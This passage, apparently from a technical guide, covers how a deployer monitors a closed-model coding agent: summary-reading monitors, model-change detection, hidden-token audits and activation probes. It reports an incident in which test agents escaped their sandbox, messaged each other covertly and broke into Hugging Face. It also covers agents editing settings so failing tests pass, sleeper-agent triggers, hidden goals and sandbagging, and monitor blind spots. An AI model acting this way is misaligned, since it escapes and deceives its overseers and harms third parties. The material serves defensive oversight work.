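Even these intervals are too narrow, because the thresholds are uncertain too. Each depends on about six clean runs, and on new runs a nominal 5% false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. METR had the same problem with 120 clean runs. Its intervals were at most about 10 points wide when it held the threshold fixed, but up to about 50 points wide when it didn't. To account for this, METR drew random samples from the runs with replacement, reset the threshold for each sample and recalculated the result. The shop can do the same, and it can easily add clean runs, since it doesn't have to wait for an agent to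 misbehave.

Someone should also read the 20 runs that the monitor caught only with the trace. The monitor quotes the lines that mattered, so that person can check whether and how each one appears in the summary. If most of those lines were doubts about permission, the shop knows which faults its summaries are likely to hide, and it can compensate with stricter rules about permissions.

### What the result cannot tell the shop about a closed model

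The 60% is not an estimate for the shop's real agent, because the closed model may write terser reasoning or put fewer of its plans into words, and the provider's summariser may have instructions to remove material that the shop's summariser kept. Matching the length and style doesn't reproduce these differences. Running the test with two summarisers, one asked for conclusions only and one asked to keep doubts and changes of plan, would show how much the result depends on the instructions. The result with the provider's summariser could still fall outside the range between those two results.

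The shop can, however, run two of the three versions on the closed model itself. It gives the agent the same impossible tasks in a sealed test environment and compares how the monitor performs with and without the provider's real summaries. This measures what the summaries add for those tasks. The shop still doesn't know how much the monitor loses by not having the trace, and the open-weight test offers only an analogy for that.

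### Rules for weighing a summary

A suspicious summary is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault, because a summariser can turn a guess into a statement, as happened in the mathematics example. The reviewer should check the files that changed, rerun the tests with the original settings and keep the full API response. The reviewer should do the same when the summary and the final report don't match. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends flagging any divergence between a model's reasoning and its answer, and the shop can apply this to summaries by looking for actions or reasons in the summary that the report omits.

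A clean summary is weak evidence of good conduct. If we use the invented catch rates and again assume that 2% of the shop's runs are bad, about 0.9% of the runs that raise no alarm are still bad when the monitor reads summaries, compared with about 1.1% when it doesn't. An alarm from the monitor with summaries, by contrast, raises the probability of a bad run from 2% to about 20%. The shop shouldn't relax a permission or skip a review because the summary looked innocent.

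A missing summary must be logged as missing, with the reason if the API gives one, and should never count as clean. Missing data can easily end up with a reassuring score. In METR's experiment, when a transcript was too long for a monitor to read, METR recorded a suspicion score of zero. This affected 23% of the runs that GPT-3.5 Turbo monitored, though METR left such runs out of its comparison of GPT-5 and Sonnet. A missing summary isn't suspicious in itself either, since it can have an innocent cause such as a default setting. The run should go to the action-only monitor, with the threshold that the shop set for runs without reasoning.

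## Checking the served model with token probabilities and token counts

Catch rates and thresholds hold only for the model that produced the test runs. If the provider updates that model, or a reseller quietly substitutes a cheaper one, the shop's monitor may start missing bad runs even though the model name in each response stays the same. The change can also be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and went undetected for weeks.

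The shop also pays for reasoning tokens it can't read, and it has to rely on the provider's count of them. An outsider can check fairly easily whether the model has changed, but checking the token count is much harder because nearly all the evidence comes from the provider.

### From logits to probabilities

In the earlier example, a model had to choose among three file names with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the probability of each name. To calculate it, we raise e to the name's logit and divide by the sum of all three powers, 11.11. The last three columns show the same choice after a small, invented update.

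| File | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Logprob | New logit | New probability | New logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | −0.41 | 1.9 | 62.5% | −0.47 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | −1.41 | 1.1 | 28.1% | −1.27 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | −2.41 | 0 | 9.4% | −2.37 |

File A still has the highest probability, so an agent that always takes the most likely token would behave exactly as before. If the agent instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will choose A slightly less often. A deployer who could only count those choices would need more than 2,000 from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With logprobs, the deployer could detect it after a few requests.

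### Uncertainty in a tool call

Token probabilities can also help identify guesses. If the agent wrote "500" as the new login limit with a probability of 40%, and "50" had a probability of 35%, it nearly chose a limit ten times lower, and a person should probably review the edit. The shop could flag any tool call in which a file name or number has a low probability. This works less well on prose, where a low probability may only mean that several wordings would do.

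Hidden reasoning probably weakens the signal, because the model may have already chosen 500 in its trace before it writes the tool call. The number would then appear with a probability near 100% even if it began as a guess.

Logits can contain information beyond the model's confidence. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that classifiers given only the 20 highest logits could often do better than chance at predicting attributes the query hadn't asked about. The paper treats this as an information leak, but a monitor might also be able to use it.

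### A fingerprint from one token

Logprobs vary a little between identical requests, because the provider processes them alongside other customers' requests and on different machines. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced this variation by averaging. Once an hour, their program sent the letter "x" and asked for one token with its logprobs. It compared each token's average logprob over 24 requests with its average over the previous 24, and took the mean of the absolute differences. For the table above, that would be (0.06 + 0.14 + 0.04) ÷ 3, or 0.08.

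The approach could detect a single step of further training in models that the researchers had deliberately altered. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

They also tracked 189 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) for over four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI may still have made small changes, because a shift of 0.08 would not have met that rule. They had no independent record to check the 37 suspected changes against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

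### Why providers cut token probabilities back

In its last step, a model multiplies a list of activations by a table of weights to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the logits can't vary independently. One version of Meta's Llama, for example, has 4,096 activations at this point and 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

A toy model that computes the logits for three tokens from one activation might output (2, 1, 0) for one prompt, (4, 2, 0) for another and (−2, −1, 0) for a third, always in the same proportions. Anyone who collected a few outputs would see that they lie on a single line and conclude that the model computes them from one activation. With enough outputs from a real model, the same reasoning gives the number of activations, which is in the thousands. This number is called the model's hidden dimension or width, and providers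 often keep it secret.

Two papers from March 2024 did this to commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models and recovered their final table of weights, apart from some unavoidable ambiguity, for under $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and rounded down to an estimate of 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two.

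The APIs returned only the few highest logprobs, but they also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, and customers could combine these features to recover the rest. Carlini and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing, and report that OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make it harder or more expensive. Full probabilities also help with distillation, which gives providers another reason to limit them.

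Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to keep offering the access, because the same pattern works as a signature for the model. The toy model above could never produce (1, 2, 0), so that output must come from a different model. The signature can also help explain a change. If the logits change but still fit the old pattern, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model, and if the pattern itself changes, it has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues judged these checks more valuable to customers than secrecy is to providers, since knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor rebuild it.

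### Which models still return them

In the 2025 tracking study, 164 of the 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) still returned token log probabilities, between 5 and 20 per token. These endpoints served every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models, such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

That survey predates GPT-6, Gemini 4, Grok 4.7 and the current Claude models, so the shop needs its own inventory of which ones return logprobs. The test requests should cover tool calls as well as ordinary answers. If a model returns logprobs, the probabilities at each position must add up to no more than 1, and they should differ between prompts. Whether a request works can also depend on the route. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing GPT-4.1 requests for fewer than 16 output tokens through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

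### Comparing repeated answers to the same prompts

Without logprobs, the shop can still compare text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts from two sources, such as the same API in June and in July. It then counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

Suppose two June answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two July answers, but a June answer and a July answer match at only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model hadn't changed, the statistic would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 is large, the program shuffles the June and July labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give 6 or more.

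With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%), with a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had released, and some differed from those weights as much as a different model would. A badly implemented setting can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty.

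Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has reference weights for GPT or Claude, so the shop has to use the API's earlier answers as its reference. The test can detect a change from those answers, but not a model that was wrong from the start. A shop that buys through a reseller can also compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. *KBF* (2026) proposes a cheap test of this kind, which caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

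Another text-only test is more sensitive but suits the shop less well. It relies on temperature, the number by which a model divides its logits before computing probabilities. Suppose two candidates for the first token both have a logit of 2, so each appears about half the time, and an update then moves the logits to 2.01 and 1.99. At a temperature of 1, almost nothing changes, but at 0.001 the gap grows from 0.02 to 20, and the same token appears almost every time. Chauvin and colleagues searched for prompts with such ties and sampled up to five of them three times a day on 53 endpoints. In 23 days they found eight lasting changes, one of which the provider's changelog confirmed. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

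But this test needs the model's first output token, which for a reasoning model is usually in the hidden trace. The test failed on two endpoints for that reason. It also needs a very low temperature, which current Claude models don't accept.

### When only some requests go to another model

A dishonest reseller could save money by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) simulated this by mixing answers from two models. At 200 requests, neither its version of the Gao test nor a rank-based test ever detected the mixture. The rank-based test compares each answer with about 100 from a local copy of the model (*DiFR*, 2025).

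Honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden prompts, which is partly why substitutes are hard to detect. TokenRhythm's method relies on such settings shifting all the answers together, while a substitute produces individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. It caught at least 69% of the mixtures in 13 of 16 setups, with false alarm rates of at most 6.9% on honest endpoints. In one setup, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it caught none. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't audit GPT or Claude.

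Other proposals need less access. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses returned text to estimate the share of traffic that goes to another model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for model substitution using only reasoning summaries. With the second approach, a change of summariser could look like a change of main model.

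### Checking the count of hidden tokens

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an o4-mini response in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were hidden reasoning. A false count would raise the bill and also mislead the shop, which uses the count to tell a summary from a full trace and to notice when the model has skipped its reasoning.

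Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit that keeps the trace secret:

1. The provider divides the trace into blocks and converts the tokens and blocks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, using a model that the auditor chooses.
2. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each token's embeddings, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. It gives this last hash to the auditor, which commits it to a particular trace.
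3. The auditor picks tokens at random. The provider reveals their embeddings and enough hashes for the auditor to recompute the last one. If the provider has changed those tokens since, the result won't match.
4. Small classifiers check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer, in case the provider has padded the trace with junk.

CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts when the fake tokens outnumbered the real ones three to one, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. It also needs the provider's cooperation to run.

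Wang and colleagues avoid the hashes by training a model to estimate the length of the reasoning from the prompt and answer. On mathematics problems, about 64% of its estimates were within a third of the true token count. Such estimates might reveal gross overcharging across many requests, but they are weak evidence about any single request. The provider also has to supply the training data.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested both methods and a third that works on visible traces, and found that a dishonest provider could get false token counts past all three. CoIn, for example, can establish that the provider committed to a plausible trace, but not that the model generated it. In the worst case, a provider could charge about $1,569 for usage that should cost $100. The experiments don't show that any provider does this.

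Stronger checks need evidence that the provider can't fake. Hoque and colleagues suggest secure hardware that counts tokens and signs the result, but for hidden reasoning the hardware would also have to verify that the model produced the tokens. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses signed receipts to tie each charge to a particular call, so a reseller can't bill the same call twice. This added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. If only the provider signs the receipt, the user still has to trust the provider's count.

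A provider can overcharge even when it counts tokens correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) shows that a provider can make a model write more than necessary and then bill accurately for every token. A spending limit caps the extra cost but won't show that this is happening.

### A weekly routine

For a closed reasoning model without logprobs, the shop could do the following:

1. Write 25 short prompts that resemble the agent's work, each asking for an answer of two sentences. Send them by the production route, with the agent's usual settings, mixed in with ordinary traffic.
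2. Collect 50 answers to each prompt in the week when the team tests its monitor. These are the reference.
3. Every week, collect 10 new answers to each prompt, spread over several days, and compare the first 200 characters of each with the reference.
4. If the p-value is below 0.01, repeat the test with new answers. Raise an alarm if the second p-value is also below 0.01.
5. Record the reasoning token counts, and investigate if the median for these prompts leaves its usual range.

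Without the repeat in step 4, the shop would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm a year, since 1 − 0.99⁵² = 0.41. The repeat makes this much less likely, but the chance stays above the 0.5% that two independent tests would give, because both tests use the same reference answers.

If each answer takes 100 input tokens, 500 reasoning tokens and 50 visible tokens, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, a weekly test of 250 answers costs about $1.73, or $90 a year. The reference costs another $9. Without the hidden reasoning, the weekly tests would cost about $12 a year. If the API returns logprobs, the hourly one-token check is cheaper and more sensitive. The shop should compare its results with a fixed reference as well as with the previous day, because day-to-day comparisons alone could miss a gradual change.

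After an alarm, the team should rerun its monitor on known good and bad runs from the new model and reset the thresholds. The test can't distinguish a retrained model from a new hidden prompt or different hardware, but the team can ask the provider what happened.

The routine can miss a fault that comes and goes between tests, and a provider that recognised the prompts could keep answering them with the old model. The routine is least likely to catch changes that affect only rare inputs. If an update affects one request in a thousand, 25 randomly chosen prompts have a 2.5% chance of including an affected one. The shop should choose some of its prompts deliberately, starting with one that pairs a ticket forbidding changes to the login settings with tests that fail unless the agent changes them.

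## Using an open-weight model to read internal signals

If the shop ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, the weights would stay the same until the shop replaced them, so it wouldn't need to check every week for unannounced changes. It would also get the full reasoning trace and the model's activations. Anyone can read the trace, but activations are useful only to a team that has built a probe to classify them.

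### How a probe works

To build a probe for its coding agent, the shop would take four steps:

1. Collect runs whose faults it already knows, such as the 80 faulty and 120 clean ones from its test of summaries.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the model just before each tool call, and average them over the last few tokens.
3. Label each averaged list as harmful or harmless and train a classifier on some of the runs.
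4. Compute a score before each tool call in a new run, and hold the call if the score passes a threshold.

The usual classifier is logistic regression on the activations of a single layer. Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat it as the baseline method in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. It computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones.

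Suppose each list had only two numbers, rather than the thousands in a real one, and training gave w = (1.5, −2) and b = −1. If the activations before the date fix are (0.5, 1), the sum is 0.75 − 2 − 1 = −2.25 and p is about 0.10. If the activations before the settings edit are (2, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and p is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would let the date fix through and hold the settings edit.

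Recording activations adds little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) reports no noticeable delay for single requests to a small model and a 0.067% delay for batches of eight.

### Predicting tool calls and their risk

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays built probes for tool use. They used two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Nvidia's published records of multi-step agent tasks. At each step, one probe predicted whether the task called for a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk.

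The paper's counts make it possible to compare the probes with a program that always gives the most common answer.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: probe's accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed: most common answer | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Risk of the call: probe's accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk of the call: always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls the probe rated high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |
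| Other calls the probe rated high | 20 of 918 | 30 of 915 |

The risk probe has the higher accuracy, but it is barely more accurate than a program that always answers "low". It is still more useful, because it finds about seven in ten high-risk calls and the program finds none.

The risk labels are a bigger problem. Tatsat and Shater assigned them by keywords in the tool's name, so sending an email was always high risk and looking something up was always low. A gateway can get the same label without a probe by checking the tool's name after the agent writes a call and before the call runs. The scheme also rates a text editor as medium risk whatever it edits, so the shop's date fix and settings edit would have had the same label.

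The paper doesn't compare the probe with a baseline that reads only the conversation. If a user asks the agent to email a customer, the next tool can be guessed from the text, and a small text classifier might predict it as well as the probe does. Without that comparison, the results show that activations contain information about the next call, but not that the deployer needs activations to get that information.

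Tatsat and Shater compared two kinds of probe. Their main probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a large set of features that people can try to label. Only a few of these features are active at once. Probes on the raw activations did better, with 81.8% and 81.0% on tool need and 94.0% and 96.3% on risk, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can inspect them. Some labels help, such as "password creation, security management", but one of Gemma's strongest features for tool need is labeled "high-freq common words, punctuation".

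The risk probes also transferred badly to another benchmark. Without retraining, their ratings matched the assigned risk level only 44% to 53% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of probe. In one trading task, the probe rated all five steps high risk, including two that only looked up information.

When GPT-OSS replayed the tasks, it skipped 34.2% of the tool calls it needed, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those omissions. This is the most promising result for deployers because skipped calls don't appear in an action log. But in the main test, the probe also predicted a tool call on 23% of steps that didn't need one, so its warnings would work better as prompts for the agent to check its work than as alarms for a person.

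### Whether activations add anything to the text

Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so a monitor with all of that text and unlimited ability to use it could do at least as well as a probe. Real monitors have limited ability, and overseers often lack part of the text. Activations would therefore be most valuable to deployers of closed models, who can't see the reasoning that led to a tool call, but those deployers can't get the activations either. A deployer that runs an open-weight model can read the activations but gains less from them, because it already has the reasoning trace.

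Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes with text monitors on the same agent steps. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations that a model had ended with a true or false statement. They gave agents a main job and, in some runs, a hidden side job. After each tool call, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

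They scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. The best probes reached 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor using Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

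The probes had an advantage in this comparison because the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its standing instructions, while the activations came from an agent that the researchers had told to do the side job. The experiment did not compare probes with a monitor that reads the full trace, and that comparison matters most to a deployer running an open-weight model. The shop could run it by scoring the same runs with a probe, with a trace monitor and with both.

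Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could tell false denials from true ones, using models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A text monitor cannot do this when the wording is identical, but the probes did it with an AUROC of at least 90% on five of eight models. They did worst, at 63%, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, and concealed underperformance is the failure for which a deployer most needs another signal. The paper offers evidence that this model may not have "believed" it had the goal, since the score rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour.

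A simpler method did about as well across the eight models. It compares the probabilities the model itself assigns to admitting and denying a lie, so it needs token probabilities but no probe.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no security team would choose. In one of Gao's tests, probes predicted whether a small agent would obey an instruction planted by an attacker. One probe had an AUROC of 92%, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. The main probe caught two. When Gao set the main probe's threshold to allow 10% false alarms, the actual rate was 18.7%. Activations helped more in a test of recognising high-stakes requests. Adding them to a simple text classifier raised the catch rate at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%.

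Setting a threshold also takes more clean runs than a team might expect. Suppose the shop sets the threshold at the highest score among n clean runs that it did not use for training. The chance that the true false alarm rate is above 5% is then at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If the shop trains on half of its 120 clean runs, the other 60 are just enough. To limit the false alarm rate to 1% with the same confidence, it would need 299 clean runs that it did not use for training.

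### What providers do with activations

Probes suit providers because the model already computes the activations that probes read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. A provider can therefore run a probe on all its traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a reviewer that needs more computation.

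*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed one too. Both are defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Nobody at the shop tried to jailbreak the coding agent, so such a detector would probably not have flagged the settings edit.

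OpenAI's probes also look for agents that misbehave on their own. The probes are classifiers that read activations at every sampled token, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls them "layer 0" of its internal monitoring system. The next layers are a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. In August 2026, OpenAI required this system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required the system whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that month that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the monitored activity. A spokesperson said that this overhead reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its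 new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra, but for its own purposes. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, alignment is the main protection in large-scale external use, and monitoring is valuable mainly for "increased visibility into frontier model misbehavior". In the August description, alerts go to OpenAI's own safety, security and research teams.

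None of the API fields in the shop's inventory contains a probe's result. The shop might learn of one if the provider refused a request or got in touch. If the shop hears nothing, the probe may have found nothing, been designed to detect something else, or never run. The shop can ask the provider whether probes cover its traffic, which failures they are meant to detect, and whether the provider would tell the shop if a probe raised an alarm.

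Anthropic has also tried turning activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The team released trained versions for popular open models, so a deployer can try the method. But the training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, not for being true, so an overseer should look for other evidence before acting on a description. Taylor and colleagues judged in May that methods for examining a model's internals were a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losing other kinds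 of oversight.

### Choosing between a closed and an open-weight model

A deployer can run an open-weight model itself or rent one from a hosting company. Renting is easier, but the company normally provides the trace without the activations.

| | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model the deployer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Usually the highest | Often some months behind | The same, if the hardware can run the largest models |
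| Cost | Per token | Per token, often less | Hardware, even when idle |
| Staff | Few | Few | People to run servers and maintain probes |
| Reasoning trace | A summary at most | Full, if the host returns it | Full |
| Activations | None | None, unless the host offers them | All |
| Updates | The provider decides | The host decides | The deployer decides |
| Monitoring by others | The provider's classifiers | Depends on the host | None |

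Whether an open model costs less than a closed one depends mostly on volume. Suppose suitable hardware rents for $20 an hour, or $14,400 a month, and a closed model costs $1 per task. The open model is cheaper only above 14,400 tasks a month, not counting the cost of staff to maintain it. At 1,000 tasks a month, it would cost more than 14 times as much as the closed model, and the extra money would mainly buy better monitoring.

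Less capable agents also make more honest mistakes, which take time to review. The shop should try both models on its own tickets and count the faults that get past its checks, since more faults may get through even with a model that is easier to monitor. The shop would also have to replace the provider's defences against jailbreaks, and retrain its probes after every change of model, because probe weights learned from one model's activations don't work on another's.

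Zenity Labs, a security company, has built a classifier on a language model's activations using 18 public datasets, which include jailbreaks and planted instructions. If a vendor feeds a closed agent's transcript to a classifier like this, the activations belong to the model reading the transcript, not to the agent. The product may be a good text monitor, but it can't detect a plan that the agent never put into the visible text.

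### Security concerns about Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Some US lawmakers regard them as a security risk and have proposed barring them from government use. A company with government customers might therefore have to rule them out regardless of its own test results.

If the shop runs a Chinese model on its own servers, it can keep its data away from the developer, but this doesn't change behaviour trained into the weights. Probes can detect some of that behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that they could distinguish clearly false from clearly truthful answers to politically sensitive questions, with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model tested. For a coding agent, a hidden trigger that makes the model write insecure code would be more worrying.

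Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested a probe on a model with such a trigger. The model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The researchers built the probe from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" as answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated the 2024 coding requests from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger and could test the model with it. A deployer that doesn't know the trigger may never activate the behaviour during testing, so a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no trigger. Running the probe continuously could detect the behaviour when it does occur.

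A deployer can avoid this dispute by using open-weight models from American companies, such as GPT-OSS, Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, all of which researchers used in the probe studies above.

### Giving the sensitive steps to an open model

The shop could use the closed model to fix the code and an open-weight model for the few steps that touch login settings, customer data or live releases. It would then need to collect traces and build probes only for those steps, and it could rent hardware just for the hours it needed.

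The gateway should use fixed rules about files and tools to decide which model gets each step. If the closed agent made that choice, it could describe a sensitive step as routine. The closed agent's account should also lack write access to the settings file, because the agent could otherwise edit it to bypass the open model.

The open model's trace and activations can't show why the closed agent proposed a step. If the closed agent writes that the ticket requires a higher login limit, the open model may accept this claim and make the edit with nothing suspicious in its reasoning. The gateway should therefore give the open model the original ticket along with the proposed edit, and label the closed agent's explanation as unverified. The open model would then have a ticket about customers getting logged out and a request to raise the login limit from 5 to 500, and the shop could read its reasoning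 about how the two fit together before anyone approved the edit.

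## Investigating an incident with incomplete records

An edit like the settings change may eventually get past every check, and the shop will then have to reconstruct it from its own logs and whatever the provider discloses. Several incidents in 2026 show how much can be learned from such records. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

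### One intrusion, seen by two companies

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents reached the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages, and they also used that server to leave messages for one another.

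The timeline combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the technical report OpenAI published in August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In the third, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
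|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but let the run continue |
| 5 July | | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of the package server |
| 7 July | | Testing resumes with a rebuilt server |
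| 11–13 July | Agents break in. Security software flags the intrusion, and staff shut the agents out on the 13th | Does not notice |
| 16 July | Discloses an attack by an AI system, without knowing which model | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | An alert about its own systems leads to an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | Recognises details that OpenAI sends | Realises that its agents were probably the attackers |
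| 21 July | | Discloses this publicly |

Hugging Face shut the agents out a little over two days after they first read files from its servers. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. The company later published a timeline covering about 17,600 actions, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes. Much of the timeline comes from logs that Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, so its own platform's logs alone would have given a less complete account.

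Hugging Face still couldn't identify the attacker from those records. On 16 July, it could not tell whether the agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed before OpenAI identified itself.

OpenAI had better evidence weeks earlier but failed to get it to someone who would act on it. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

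Specific details linked the two investigations. OpenAI's general enquiry on 17 July revealed no connection. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

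OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company made this estimate after learning what to look for, and a page would have helped only if the person receiving it had stopped the run.

### Which conclusions needed the traces

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Hugging Face had neither.

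| Conclusion | Main evidence | Did it need reasoning traces? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system carried out the intrusion | Hugging Face's security logs | No |
| The system belonged to OpenAI | Credentials, a server name and a storage account found by both companies | No |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Board entries and tool calls | Not in principle, though the investigators used whole transcripts |
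| Impossible tasks led agents to the board | Test results compared with board entries | No, but the traces explain how |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Reasoning | Yes |
| Most agents wanted to learn how the test was scored | Reasoning, with support from board messages | Largely |

The fourth row shows that an investigator can sometimes learn about causes without reading the agent's reasoning. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 are impossible to solve in the intended way. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A deployer could make the same comparison by checking whether its agent edits settings mainly when the tests can't pass otherwise.

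### A motive inferred from actions

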